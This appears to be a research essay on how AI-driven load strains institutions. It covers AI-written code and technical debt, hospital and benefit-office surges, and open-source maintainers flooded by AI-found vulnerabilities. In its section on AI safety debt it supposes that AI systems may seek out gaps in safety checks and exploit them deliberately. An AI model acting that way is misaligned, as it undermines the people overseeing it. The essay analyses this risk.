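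The number of problems can also grow while their share stays level or falls. Each developer at the company reverted about 40 percent more changes than before but submitted about 80 percent more in all, and the codebase grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026. In the Cursor projects, warnings grew roughly in line with the amount of code. Both sets of results are consistent with AI writing much more code of about the same quality as what people wrote before.

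The settings also differed, since a company can require review and tests that a volunteer project may lack. The company study also covered better models, because it ran to April 2026, whereas the Cursor data ended in August 2025. These studies can't separate the effect of better models from that of better supervision.

Tracking individual lines of code comes closer to measuring the interest on technical debt. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked lines in 182 open-source projects for about a year. Later changes altered AI-written and human-written lines at similar overall rates, but bug fixes altered AI-written lines at a 49 percent higher rate. The absolute difference was small. After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0 percent of AI-written lines and 2.7 percent of human-written ones. AI-written changes also introduced serious security warnings at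 about 1.5 times the human rate per line.

Projects that merged a larger share of changes without review tended to have a larger maintenance burden from AI-written code, by about 6 percent for every ten percentage points of unreviewed changes. This is a correlation, and projects that skip review more often may differ in other ways. Still, it is a reason to worry about reviewers who are too busy to read what they approve.

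The finding about corrections is less secure than it looks. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports 88 versions of a survival analysis on 854,139 lines from 215 projects. The researchers also repeated the designs of five published studies and found that one reasonable choice could alter the result of each. Whether AI-written code appeared to need more correction depended on how they classified later changes. Rules based on keywords such as "fix" agreed poorly with human judgement, while AI classifiers did much better. Code from Devin, an agent that works largely alone, sometimes appeared to need changing sooner, but the difference mostly vanished once the analysis accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together. Code from agents under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in most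 versions. Together, the studies in this section indicate that AI greatly increases the amount of code to maintain, but its effect on the upkeep each line needs remains uncertain.

### How much of the new code reaches users

Code that nobody releases can't burden the public much. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because developers from the same year might have used AI undetected. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers saved 180 percent more sets of changes and worked on 50 percent more projects, but made only 30 percent more releases. In four large app stores, the number of new apps grew but their total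 use did not.

The researchers attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. Suppose writing code accounts for half the cost of producing software. In a standard model with that elasticity, unlimited free code from AI would raise output by at most 26 percent if human effort at other stages stayed the same.

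This result partly weakens and partly supports the overload claim. Reviewers and release managers limit how much AI-written code reaches the public, so a large increase in drafted code need not lead to a similar increase in released software. But they can do this only if they keep checking the code. The company in the 2026 study relieved its bottleneck by having humans check less, and other organisations under pressure to ship may do the same.

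### Postponed updates and unpaid maintainers

Most programs contain components that other people wrote, known as dependencies, and someone has to update them when their makers fix a flaw. The Linux Foundation's 2026 report on AI and software security suggests that AI is adding to this work. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) summarises the report's survey, in which 60 percent of organisations and projects said AI tools had increased their dependencies and 16 percent reported a decrease. The survey also found that 58 percent were shipping code faster than security reviewers could keep up with. Among practitioners, 83 percent worried about the volume of updates, and 44 percent felt prepared for it.

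The most common reason for postponing a fix was fear of breaking something (28 percent), ahead of lack of time (22 percent). Technical debt therefore makes a system harder to fix. Updating a tangled system is risky, so people postpone it, and the system falls further behind.

Linux Foundation Research's *AI Security Survey* (2026) had only 308 respondents and reports their beliefs rather than measurements. It recruited them by open invitation, which may have attracted people who were already worried. The OpenSSF article is by the chief executive of ActiveState, which sponsored the research and sells managed open-source components.

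Scans of actual software show a similar pattern, though they again come from a company with a commercial interest in the results. Cyentia's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) draws on the security firm Veracode's scans of 1.6 million applications. The share of organisations with flaws left open for more than a year rose from 74 to 82 percent in one year. Flaw rates fell slightly, so new software was not getting worse, but the capacity to fix flaws had barely changed.

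Many maintainers of shared components are volunteers. Companies that use their work rarely pay for it, because it is free whether or not they contribute. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a policy paper that contrasts the Linux Foundation, which took in about $292 million in 2024, with the Apache Software Foundation, which relies heavily on volunteers and took in about $2.4 million. AI makes it easy to send these maintainers new code, but a person still has to judge it. A fix for a flaw in a widely used component may also have to pass through several other projects in sequence, each with its own maintainers.

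The backdoor in XZ Utils, which predates this flood, shows how an overworked maintainer can put others at risk. XZ Utils is a set of compression programs found in most versions of Linux. In 2022 its sole active maintainer, Lasse Collin, responded to complaints about slow progress by explaining that the project was an unpaid hobby and that he had long-term mental health problems. A helpful contributor who used the name Jia Tan gradually took over much of the work, and in early 2024 hid a backdoor in two releases. The backdoor could have given an attacker control of a great many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. Most major Linux distributions had not yet put the compromised versions into their stable releases.

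Here, overload in one tiny project nearly caused worldwide damage, which supports the idea that an institution's size is a poor guide to how much depends on it. But the maintainer's exhaustion became a threat only because a patient attacker exploited it.

### Whether AI can repay the debt

AI can also do the maintenance that people postpone. The best evidence comes from migrations, which are large conversions of code from one form to another. They are tedious, so companies often put them off for years. In 2025, Ziftci and colleagues described 39 migrations at Google to replace a type of identification number that was running out of room. Three developers made 595 sets of changes in a year, and AI wrote about 69 percent of the individual edits. The developers estimated that using AI halved the time they spent. Airbnb used AI to convert almost 3,500 test files in six weeks, a job it had expected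 to take a year and a half by hand.

Both companies estimated the savings themselves, and both had automated tests to catch mistakes. Many old systems have few tests, and the people who understood them may have retired. AI can write the missing tests, but if it infers them from the existing code, the tests may preserve an old mistake as if it were intended. Even a perfect refactoring would not have fixed Southwest's problem, because refactoring keeps a program's behaviour the same, and Southwest's program could not deal with past cancellations.

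Evidence from everyday work is mixed. Horikawa and colleagues found in 2025 that AI agents set out to refactor code in about a quarter of the changes examined, mostly through small edits such as renaming variables. At the company with the doubling target, maintenance work grew as fast as output overall, so developers did not spend the whole gain on new features. However, AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only about 12 percent in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. If that pattern is general, AI helps least with older code, which is likely to have the most debt. In Xia and Miller's projects, AI agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to AI-written code, and people made the rest.

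A controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues gives another reason for optimism. Developers added a feature to a program with or without AI, and then other developers extended the result without AI. The second group worked about equally fast whether or not the first had used AI. The program was small, though, and each person worked on it only briefly, so debt had little time to accumulate.

Models have improved considerably since most of these studies collected their data, which makes the technical limits likely to shrink. The incentives may change less. AI reduces the cost of repaying debt and the cost of taking on more, and a manager with cheap programming labour still has to choose between a new feature and a repair that customers won't notice. (Security teams face a sharper version of this choice when AI finds flaws and drafts the patches.)

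### AI safety debt

*Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (2026) applies the debt metaphor to AI developers. It defines AI safety debt as the cost of closing the gaps between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs. It argues that this debt is growing rapidly in the most advanced systems because developers in a hurry often choose safety measures that won't work on more capable and less transparent models.

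Suppose a developer checks a model by having staff read a sample of its work. This may be adequate while the model writes short answers, but once it completes projects that would take a person several days, the same staff can read only a small fraction of what it does. The developer now lacks an adequate method, even though it didn't postpone any work that was due at the start. A list of such gaps, with an estimated cost and a date for closing each, would at least make them harder to forget under the pressure of the next release. It would also show whether the safety team was falling behind, much as a maintenance backlog does for a hospital.

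The paper identifies four ways in which safety debt is harder to manage than technical debt. One is that capabilities and uses change unpredictably, so the debt can grow suddenly. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models low mainly because their capabilities were limited, and a developer relying on limited capabilities takes on more safety debt each time its models improve.

Closing a gap may also require solving an open scientific problem. Programmers can usually estimate, at least roughly, how much work a rewrite will take because they have done similar ones. Nobody can reliably estimate the work needed to develop a method that doesn't exist yet, so the principal in such a case is unknown, and it may be impossible to close the gap by any given date. A developer's list of gaps would also omit those the developer hadn't discovered, so a short list could reflect either good safety work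 or a poor search for problems.

Tangled code in a payroll program fails by accident, but attackers, and AI systems themselves, may actively look for the gaps and for the worst moment to exploit them. The person behind the XZ backdoor, for example, deliberately targeted a tired maintainer. When people or AI systems cause failures deliberately, averages from past failures are a poor guide to future ones.

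Finally, most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the company that developed the AI. Southwest paid for much of the damage from its software through refunds and lost sales, which gave it a strong reason to fix the problem. An AI developer whose postponed work led to a disaster might bear only a small part of the harm, and might have gained customers by releasing its model sooner.

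## Hospitals and benefit offices under sudden surges

Neglected bridges and tangled software weaken over years for several reasons at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from overload. The effect of overload is easier to isolate during a sudden surge. When an epidemic fills a hospital or a recession sends millions of people to benefit offices, load rises within days while staff, buildings and software stay almost the same. Researchers can then compare busy institutions with quiet ones, or the same institution in busy and quiet weeks. Economists call this a natural experiment because researchers don't choose who faces the surge. The COVID-19 pandemic created two large natural experiments in the United States, in hospitals and in the state offices that pay unemployment benefits.

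### Deaths in crowded hospitals

In *Association between caseload surge and COVID-19 survival in 558 U.S. hospitals*, Kadri, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied 144,116 adults with COVID-19 who entered hospital between March and August 2020. For each hospital and month, they calculated a surge index, which is the number of COVID-19 patients, weighted by severity of illness, relative to the hospital's pre-pandemic beds. They ranked the hospital-months by this index and compared the odds of death or discharge to a hospice in the busier ones with the odds in the quieter half.

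| Rank on the surge index | Odds of death compared with the quieter half |
|---|---|
| 50th to 75th percentile | 1.11 |
| 75th to 90th percentile | 1.24 |
| 90th to 95th percentile | 1.42 |
| 95th to 99th percentile | 1.59 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 2.00 |

With doubled odds of death, a patient with a 15 percent chance of dying in a quiet month would have about a 26 percent chance in the most crowded months, which is slightly less than double the risk. Kadri and colleagues estimate that strain may account for 5,868 deaths, or 23 percent of all deaths in the sample, with a plausible range of 14 to 32 percent.

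Inexperience with a new disease can't explain much of this. The link between crowding and death was stronger in the summer of 2020 than in the spring, although doctors had better treatments by then. ACP Hospitalist's *One in five COVID-19 deaths during delta wave may have resulted from hospital strain* (2024) describes a later study of 223,380 patients in 620 hospitals. The study found higher mortality during surges in late 2021 too, in every type of hospital, from small ones with a single intensive care unit to those with the most advanced equipment.

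A more serious alternative explanation is that the patients were sicker. A full hospital may send home people it would have admitted in a quiet month, and the patients it does admit will then die more often even if their care is just as good. Kadri and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between patients, and they also found the link separately among patients on ordinary wards, in intensive care and on ventilators. But hospital records leave out much of what doctors see at the bedside, and the researchers acknowledge that unrecorded differences may remain, so the true share could be well below 23 percent.

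### Whether harm rises steadily or suddenly

*Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2013) looked for a level of crowding above which hospital deaths rise in ordinary years. It used German records from 2004 and 2005 for 82,280 patients with heart attacks, strokes, pneumonia and three other dangerous conditions, in 256 hospital departments. The study followed each patient for a week and recorded the department's peak occupancy during the stay. Crowding had no detectable effect on deaths until occupancy passed 92.5 percent, after which deaths rose steeply. About one patient in six experienced crowding above that level, and it accounted for one in seven of the deaths among them. Those 78 deaths were just under 2 percent of all deaths in the sample.

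Kuntz and colleagues explain the threshold by saying that a department first uses up its reserves. It fills its empty beds, brings in temporary staff and cancels planned operations. Doctors and nurses work harder and put the sickest patients first. When these reserves run out, staff start to take less care even with seriously ill people, and stress leads them to make more mistakes. The records are consistent with this account but can't be used to test it, since they don't show what staff did.

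Early discharge could produce a false threshold. If doctors make room by sending healthier patients home, those who remain will be sicker on average. Kuntz and colleagues kept discharged patients in the analysis and counted them as survivors, so that early discharges could not raise the death rate. They also modelled discharge decisions separately, relying on the fact that few patients go home on Sundays, whatever their condition. This gave a threshold of 92.4 percent, almost the same as before.

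The exact figure matters less than it seems to, because it is imprecise and thresholds differ elsewhere. The researchers had no reliable count of beds, so they treated each department's busiest night as full capacity, and their uncertainty range is 89 to 96 percent. In *Survival among people hospitalized with COVID-19 in Switzerland*, survival was stable until 70 percent of intensive care beds were full, then fell from 81 to 78 percent when occupancy reached 80 percent. *Emergency department crowding increases 10-day mortality for non-critical patients* puts the threshold at 90 percent for a Finnish emergency department.

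Harm rises more steadily when measured by waiting time. *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025), by Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), covers 6.7 million people who visited emergency departments and survived the visit. Compared with similar patients who spent two hours there, the odds of dying within 30 days of discharge were 1.1 times as high for those who spent three hours, 1.6 times for six hours and 2.1 times for twelve. ONS adjusted for age, existing illnesses and many other factors, but it had no data on overcrowding, and some people stay longer because they need a specialist.

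Each extra hour of waiting may do about the same harm, but total harm can still rise sharply above some occupancy threshold because, as in the queueing models, most of the extra hours come when the hospital is almost full.

Crowding is also not always linked to more deaths. *Emergency department crowding and mortality in 14 Swedish emergency departments*, which covers 2.4 million visits, found that crowding was associated with death within 7 days but not within 30. It found clear evidence of harm in Stockholm and none in another county.

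### Which patients hospitals protected

Triage protected some patients from the surge. *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* tracked five conditions in Alberta and Ontario, Canada. As hospitals filled up, death rates rose among COVID patients but not among people admitted with one of these conditions who didn't have COVID.

In the spring of 2020, the odds of dying after an operation rose 38 percent more in American hospitals with very high numbers of COVID patients than in those with few, according to *Association Between the COVID-19 Pandemic and Insurance-Based Disparities in Mortality After Major Surgery*. Urgent and emergency operations accounted for the increase, while planned operations showed no clear change. The strain of treating one group of patients therefore affected the care of another.

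The kind of extra work also matters. In England in 2016 and 2017, unexpected arrivals of people with minor complaints barely affected the care of seriously ill patients, except when far more came than the emergency department had planned for. Urgent cases may be similarly safe if most AI-driven load consists of trivial requests that staff can recognise quickly. That may be harder for an official, who has to rely on what the applicant wrote, than for an emergency nurse, who can see the patient.

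Hospitals also create some retry load. Hoe (2022), in *Does Hospital Crowding Matter?*, studied nearly random changes in emergency admissions to English trauma and orthopaedic departments. When admissions rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, unplanned readmissions rose by 4.1 percent, apparently because patients went home "quicker and sicker". Since the changes were nearly random, a sicker mix of incoming patients is unlikely to explain the result. But if ten patients in a hundred normally came back, this increase would raise the number only to about 10.4. Returns on that scale add to a hospital's load but could keep it overloaded only if it had almost no slack to begin with.

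### The unemployment claims of 2020

American states run their own unemployment insurance programmes under federal rules. Before 2020, the weekly record for new claims was 695,000. In late March and early April 2020, states received more than six million a week, and claims stayed above the old record every week for the rest of the year.

The offices had lost much of their spare capacity beforehand. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes their condition in *Unemployment Insurance* (2022). Funding for administration fell by 21 percent between 2010 and 2019, or about 32 percent after inflation. Unemployment also fell sharply in those years, so the offices may have had enough staff for the claims they were receiving. Many still ran software from the 1970s and 1980s, and few had tested it with large numbers of claims.

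In March 2020, the states made about 97 percent of first unemployment payments within three weeks, but by June they made only 52 percent in that time. People waiting for money delayed their rent, spent their retirement savings or went to food pantries. Some also called repeatedly. According to a state audit, *GDOL's unemployment insurance pandemic response*, Georgia's labour department received 635,000 calls in March, six times as many as the month before, and more than nine million in April and May. It answered 4 percent. If each call had that chance of being answered, a person would have needed 25 calls on average to reach someone.

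Most of these calls never connected, so they took up little staff time. A repeated claim takes more staff time because somebody has to process it. Navarrete (2026), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, notes that some of the new claims may have come from people who had heard nothing back and were unsure whether they had filed correctly. Nobody seems to have measured how much work these repeat attempts added.

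### Old and new computer systems

Navarrete compares the 28 states whose benefit systems still used COBOL, a programming language from 1959, with the 22 that had replaced it. Before the pandemic, the COBOL states had a smaller share of payments that were more than 70 days late, so their ordinary performance showed no sign of a problem. Once the surge began, that share rose by 2.1 percentage points more in the COBOL states than in the others, or by about 4 points after adjusting for additional differences between the states.

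Modern software helped only modestly, however. From June to December 2020, about 19 percent of payments in the average state were more than 70 days late, and states without COBOL also did badly. A replacement system that worked well in normal times could still be overwhelmed by nine times the previous record number of claims.

Navarrete also found that card spending fell by 2.8 percentage points more in the COBOL states, and puts the cost to the economy at $40 billion or more. These estimates are less certain. People in those states were more cautious about COVID, which would have reduced their spending anyway, and adjusting for how each state voted in 2016 lowered the spending estimate from 4.1 points to 2.8. The difference in spending also looks large next to such a small difference in very late payments, though Navarrete points out that the data on delays leave out the time people spent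 trying to file and everyone on the new programme for the self-employed. Even a tenth of the estimated cost would exceed the roughly $500 million that Navarrete thinks it would cost to modernise all 28 systems, a figure that assumes the other states could do it as cheaply as Wisconsin planned to.

### Speed, fraud and new checks

Offices had strong reasons to pay first and check later. Federal rules gave a state one week to resolve a doubt about a person's eligibility, after which it had to pay for the week claimed. Congress had also created a programme for self-employed people, who don't normally qualify, and at first let applicants certify without documents that they had lost their work because of the pandemic. This got money to people whom the ordinary system would have rejected or kept waiting, but criminals could also easily claim benefits with stolen identities.

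GAO's *More Fraud Has Been Found in Federal COVID Funding* estimates that fraud cost between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. The Labor Department thinks GAO's method "likely overestimates" the amount, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). By May 2023, states had recovered only $1.2 billion, about 1 percent of GAO's estimate.

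The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* lists the earlier decline in funding and staff as a cause, along with haste. California was both slow to pay claims and easy to defraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Report chronicles missteps by state unemployment agencies that left millions in the lurch* (2021) reports at least $11 billion in fraudulent claims there and another $19 billion under investigation, including thousands of claims in the names of prison inmates. State auditors blamed poor planning for both the delays and the fraud. A better-prepared agency could presumably have paid legitimate claims sooner and stopped more fraud.

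California's efforts to catch up then delayed honest claimants again. In September 2020, it stopped accepting new claims for two weeks while it worked on its backlog and installed an automated identity check. Around the end of the year, it froze about 1.4 million existing claims on suspicion of fraud. Many of the claimants were entitled to the money but had to prove their identity before they could receive more.

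Here one overload led to another. The surge of genuine claims encouraged hasty payment, which attracted false claims, which in turn created work for investigators and new delays for everyone else. There is good evidence that the surge and the need for speed made fraud easier. It is less clear how much the later checks slowed payments nationally, because states recorded how late payments were but not why. The sequence stayed within one public programme, although banks, police and identity theft victims had to deal with some of the consequences.

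### How service recovered

Hiring more staff helped, but not immediately. GAO interviewed officials in six states, and all six states had hired people but were short of experienced staff. In Wisconsin, the unit that handled rejected claims grew from 16 people to 140. Rejections had risen from between 50,000 and 100,000 a year to more than 250,000, and the new federal programmes made each one harder to resolve, so the staff had to grow faster than the number of cases.

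Simpler rules helped too. Many in Congress wanted to raise benefits to a larger share of each person's former wages, but the states' software could not have made that change quickly. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week to every recipient's benefits. This was quick to carry out but expensive, and most recipients received more than they had earned at work.

The extra federal programmes ended in September 2021, and by the end of that year new claims were back to about their level before the pandemic. The delays lasted longer. In February 2022, the states made only 63 percent of first payments on time. Eighteen percent of the people who received their first payment that month had waited more than ten weeks, compared with less than 1 percent in March 2020. These figures make the recovery look slower than it was, because they count a late claim only when the office pays it, so an office looks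 worse while it clears its oldest cases. Even so, some people were still waiting months for their money nearly two years after the surge began.

Hospital death rates recovered sooner. *Seasonal COVID-19 surge related hospital volumes and case fatality rates* reports that in one large American health system, the odds of death were 2.64 times as high during the winter surge of 2020 as before it, and returned to their earlier level afterward. During surges, hospitals opened extra beds and moved staff to them, but care in those beds was worse. *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk* estimates that the risk of death in intensive care rose by 31 percent for each doubling of a unit's original capacity.

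Hospitals recovered faster partly because emergency care, unlike a benefit claim, can't be delayed for months. They postponed less urgent operations instead. England's waiting list for planned treatment grew from about 4.6 million cases before the pandemic to a peak of nearly 7.8 million in 2023, after the emergency had ended.

Better preparation could prevent some of these deaths. Kuntz and colleagues calculate that 34 percent of the deaths from crowding in their sample would not have happened if nearby hospitals had shared their capacity. Moving a patient from a department that is 97 percent full to one that is 85 percent full makes that patient safer without endangering anyone in the second department. Extra beds with staff on call only for the fullest days would save as many lives as permanently staffed beds and cost 43 percent less. But sharing works only if nearby hospitals have spare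 capacity, and in an epidemic they may all fill up at once.

### From epidemics to AI

Neither system collapsed. The benefit offices paid out about $849 billion between April 2020 and December 2021, and even in the worst months they made about half of first payments on time. Hospitals kept treating patients, although thousands of people probably died who would have lived in quieter months. A surge several times larger than any in an institution's history can therefore do great harm without destroying the institution. But the federal government could still borrow, change the rules and send money, so we don't know what would have happened if it had been overloaded as well.

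The benefit offices are a closer model for overload caused by AI than the hospitals. AI doesn't make people ill, so it would have to overload hospitals indirectly, for example through cyberattacks or a flood of paperwork. The link between crowding and death shows how dangerous an overloaded hospital can be, but it isn't evidence that AI would cause the overload. AI could directly increase the number of benefit claims, both honest and false, and make stolen identities more convincing. It could also help the offices by doing some of the work of reading documents and spotting duplicates, which agencies have begun to try. New staff in 2020 had to learn complicated rules during the crisis, but an AI system that already knew them could handle many more claims at short notice. Whether this would be enough depends partly on whether the system could recognise AI-made forgeries.

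Lasting overload would strain institutions differently from a sudden surge. A hospital can cancel planned operations and ask its nurses to work overtime for a month, but not for ten years. But if AI-driven load grows more slowly than benefit claims did in March 2020, institutions will have time to hire staff and replace old software.

They may not use that time. The surges of 2020 were obvious and Congress responded within weeks, but its interest in repairing the unemployment system faded. It authorised $2 billion for reform, but The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, complains in *Our Unemployment System Needs Modernizing. Trump Is Doing the Opposite* that the government has since changed direction.

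A country can put up with overload for a long time without officially declaring an emergency, as England has in its emergency departments. RCEM, the professional body for Britain's emergency doctors, estimates that 15,860 deaths in England in 2025 were associated with long waits. RCEM campaigns for more resources, and its estimate relies on earlier research that found one additional death for every 72 patients who waited between eight and twelve hours for a bed. Even half that number would exceed the 5,868 deaths that Kadri and colleagues linked to crowding in the American hospitals they studied during the first six months of the pandemic.

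## Security teams facing AI-found vulnerabilities

Since the spring of 2026, AI tools have been finding real security flaws in widely used programs faster than the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, can check and fix them. AI itself is causing this surge, whereas the surges of 2020 came from a virus and a recession.

### From discovery to installation

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could exploit. Fixing one takes several steps, usually done by different people. Someone finds the flaw and reports it privately to the program's maintainers, who work out whether it is real and how serious it is, a step called triage. The maintainers then write a fix, called a patch, and release a new version. The flaw gets a number in a public list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and a government database adds details that help others judge its urgency.

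Everyone who runs the software still has to install the new version, and many are slow to do it. In 2017 attackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw that the software's developers had fixed two months earlier.

AI has made the first of these steps very cheap but has helped much less with the others. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, cites an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times the cost of the scan, not including any fixes.

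Open-source projects, which let anyone use and inspect their code, seldom have a budget for such reviews. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, and that each might take a maintainer two to eight hours. Some projects now receive hundreds at once. Two hundred reports at two hours each would take one person ten weeks of full-time work.

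The security mailing list for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, received two or three reports a week in 2024 and five to ten a day by March 2026, according to *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source* (2026). In May its lead developer, Linus Torvalds, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many reports were duplicates. People running similar AI tools on the same code find the same flaws, and a maintainer has to read each report to learn that it is a duplicate.

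### The curl project in 2026

Curl is a data transfer program whose maintainers struggled with AI-written reports. Its history is unusually well documented because its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes about it almost every week. He says it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and many other products. The team is small, and Stenberg works on curl full-time.

At first most of the AI-written reports were false. One that Stenberg shows in talks describes a function that doesn't exist and a crash that doesn't happen. curl paid bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting real vulnerabilities, so people had a reason to submit whatever an AI tool produced. According to *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, the share of valid reports fell from above 15 percent to below 5, and twenty reports in three weeks contained no real vulnerability. The project ended its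 bounty on February 1, 2026. By April, Stenberg was saying that curl had "stopped getting AI slop security reports" (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Removing the reward probably helped, but AI tools were also getting better.

The accurate reports that followed were harder to deal with. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (May 2026) that curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four or five times that of 2024. The reports were long and detailed, and for each one he had to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find when the flaw entered the code and explain it to the public. His wife worried about his working hours for the first time. None of the flaws was rated high or critical on curl's four-level scale. The last flaw rated that severe was from October 2023.

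The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, described the result as "fine". The team rested and returned to work it had neglected. Paying customers kept their support, no new companies bought contracts out of worry, and no emergency arose. The pause was a rare but mild test of what happens when a security team stops accepting reports. An attacker who used an unreported flaw that month would not have announced it, and Stenberg admitted that it was too early to know. The pause also did not reduce the number of undiscovered flaws.

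October was the worst month for the curl team. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the next release would come early because of a flaw rated high, only the third such flaw since 2021. The release fixed 24 vulnerabilities after six weeks of work instead of the usual eight, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of October 16, 2026. The team also adapted the fixes for three older versions, which took 55 more patches. A few days later, the team began receiving about ten new reports a day (*Daniel's week*, October 24).

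Stenberg responded with a new policy, explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). From October 26, people would report low- and medium-severity flaws on a public page, and only more serious ones would stay private until curl had fixed them. More than 90 percent of past submissions had been below high severity. He hoped that more people would help assess and fix the public flaws, but acknowledged that attackers would see them too and would have slightly longer to exploit them. The key maintainers, he wrote, all felt "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink". The project also reduced the number of code changes each contributor could have open at once to two.

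November was calmer. *Daniel's week* of November 21, 2026 says that curl received eight reports that week, none of which turned out to be a vulnerability. By then the project had accepted code from more than 200 people that year, a record, and many of the newcomers were using AI. *Daniel's week* of December 5 says that another 25 minor findings from Anthropic were waiting and that the team had postponed them until after its next release. That release was due to fix 19 vulnerabilities in eight weeks, or just over two a week, compared with four a week in October.

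So the backlog at curl did not grow without limit the way it does in a queue past its tipping point. The maintainers turned work away, accepted a somewhat higher risk for users, gained new helpers and kept shipping releases. The helpers matter most for the overload claim, because the tools that produced the reports also gave many helpers the confidence to contribute. But they also add work, since Stenberg now spends more of his time reviewing their contributions.

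One source of new work at curl does resemble retry load. According to Stenberg, whenever the project announces fixes, researchers with AI tools immediately search them for mistakes and the surrounding code for similar flaws. If each fix led on average to more than one new valid report, the work would never end. The calmer weeks of November suggest that curl was below that level, at least then.

curl is also better placed than most projects. It has a full-time leader, paying customers and a famous name that attracts volunteers. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, a library that programs use to encrypt their connections, have announced that they will stop work on it in April 2027. The notice that Stenberg quotes does not blame AI for this. But it shows how work passes on when a team gives up. Because no replacement team has appeared, curl plans to drop support for Mbed TLS in the spring, as *Daniel's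 week* of November 14, 2026 explains, and people who use the two together will have to change their own software.

### Project Glasswing

Much of the load on open-source maintainers comes from Anthropic's attempt to help them. Its Project Glasswing, announced on April 7, 2026, gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help, before other firms and researchers could use anything comparable (*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026). Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. It wanted the flaws fixed before attackers had similar models.

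Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, posted the first totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and Anthropic's own dashboard (2026) gives later ones:

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
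| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, even though the share with one rose from 6 to 12 percent. Over this period, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and learned of about 23 patches a week.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave several reasons for the low figure in May. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time had not yet passed. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic misses some patches. The company also conceded that it was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

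By late August, the 90-day period could no longer explain why any of the first 1,596 flaws lacked a known patch. Even if every patch known in November had fixed one of them, about 60 percent would still have had no known patch more than five months after the first count. This may overstate the problem a little, because some of the early reports may not have described separate flaws. Anthropic removed duplicates and withdrawn findings from its totals in November, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

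Findings also pile up before they reach maintainers. Anthropic hired six outside firms to check the model's findings, and by November they had reviewed 6,376, about one in six. Anthropic sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers without that check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. VulnCheck, a security company, calculated that after five months only 9.8 percent of all findings had reached a maintainer and that maintainers had fixed 0.8 percent. Those percentages include thousands of findings that nobody had reviewed, so they measure the whole queue better than they measure the maintainers' speed.

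In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that so few flaws had patches, wrote that there was "something fishy about the data", and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. He also denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models, but *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* cites tests by American and British government bodies that put it well ahead. The maintainers' workload is an ordinary explanation for the slow patching.

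His complaint about the data is harder to dismiss. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later confirm nobody altered it, but they can't check most of the details yet. The firms Anthropic hired judged 94 percent of the findings they reviewed to be real, a figure that includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Results from curl, a project that receives such findings, provide a rough check. In November it received 45 from a related Anthropic programme. By the middle of the month it had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and regarded almost all the others as ordinary bugs, Stenberg reports. The two figures measure different things, but a reader who takes "real" to mean "dangerous" will greatly overestimate the danger. The load is the same either way, because somebody has to assess each finding to learn which kind it is.

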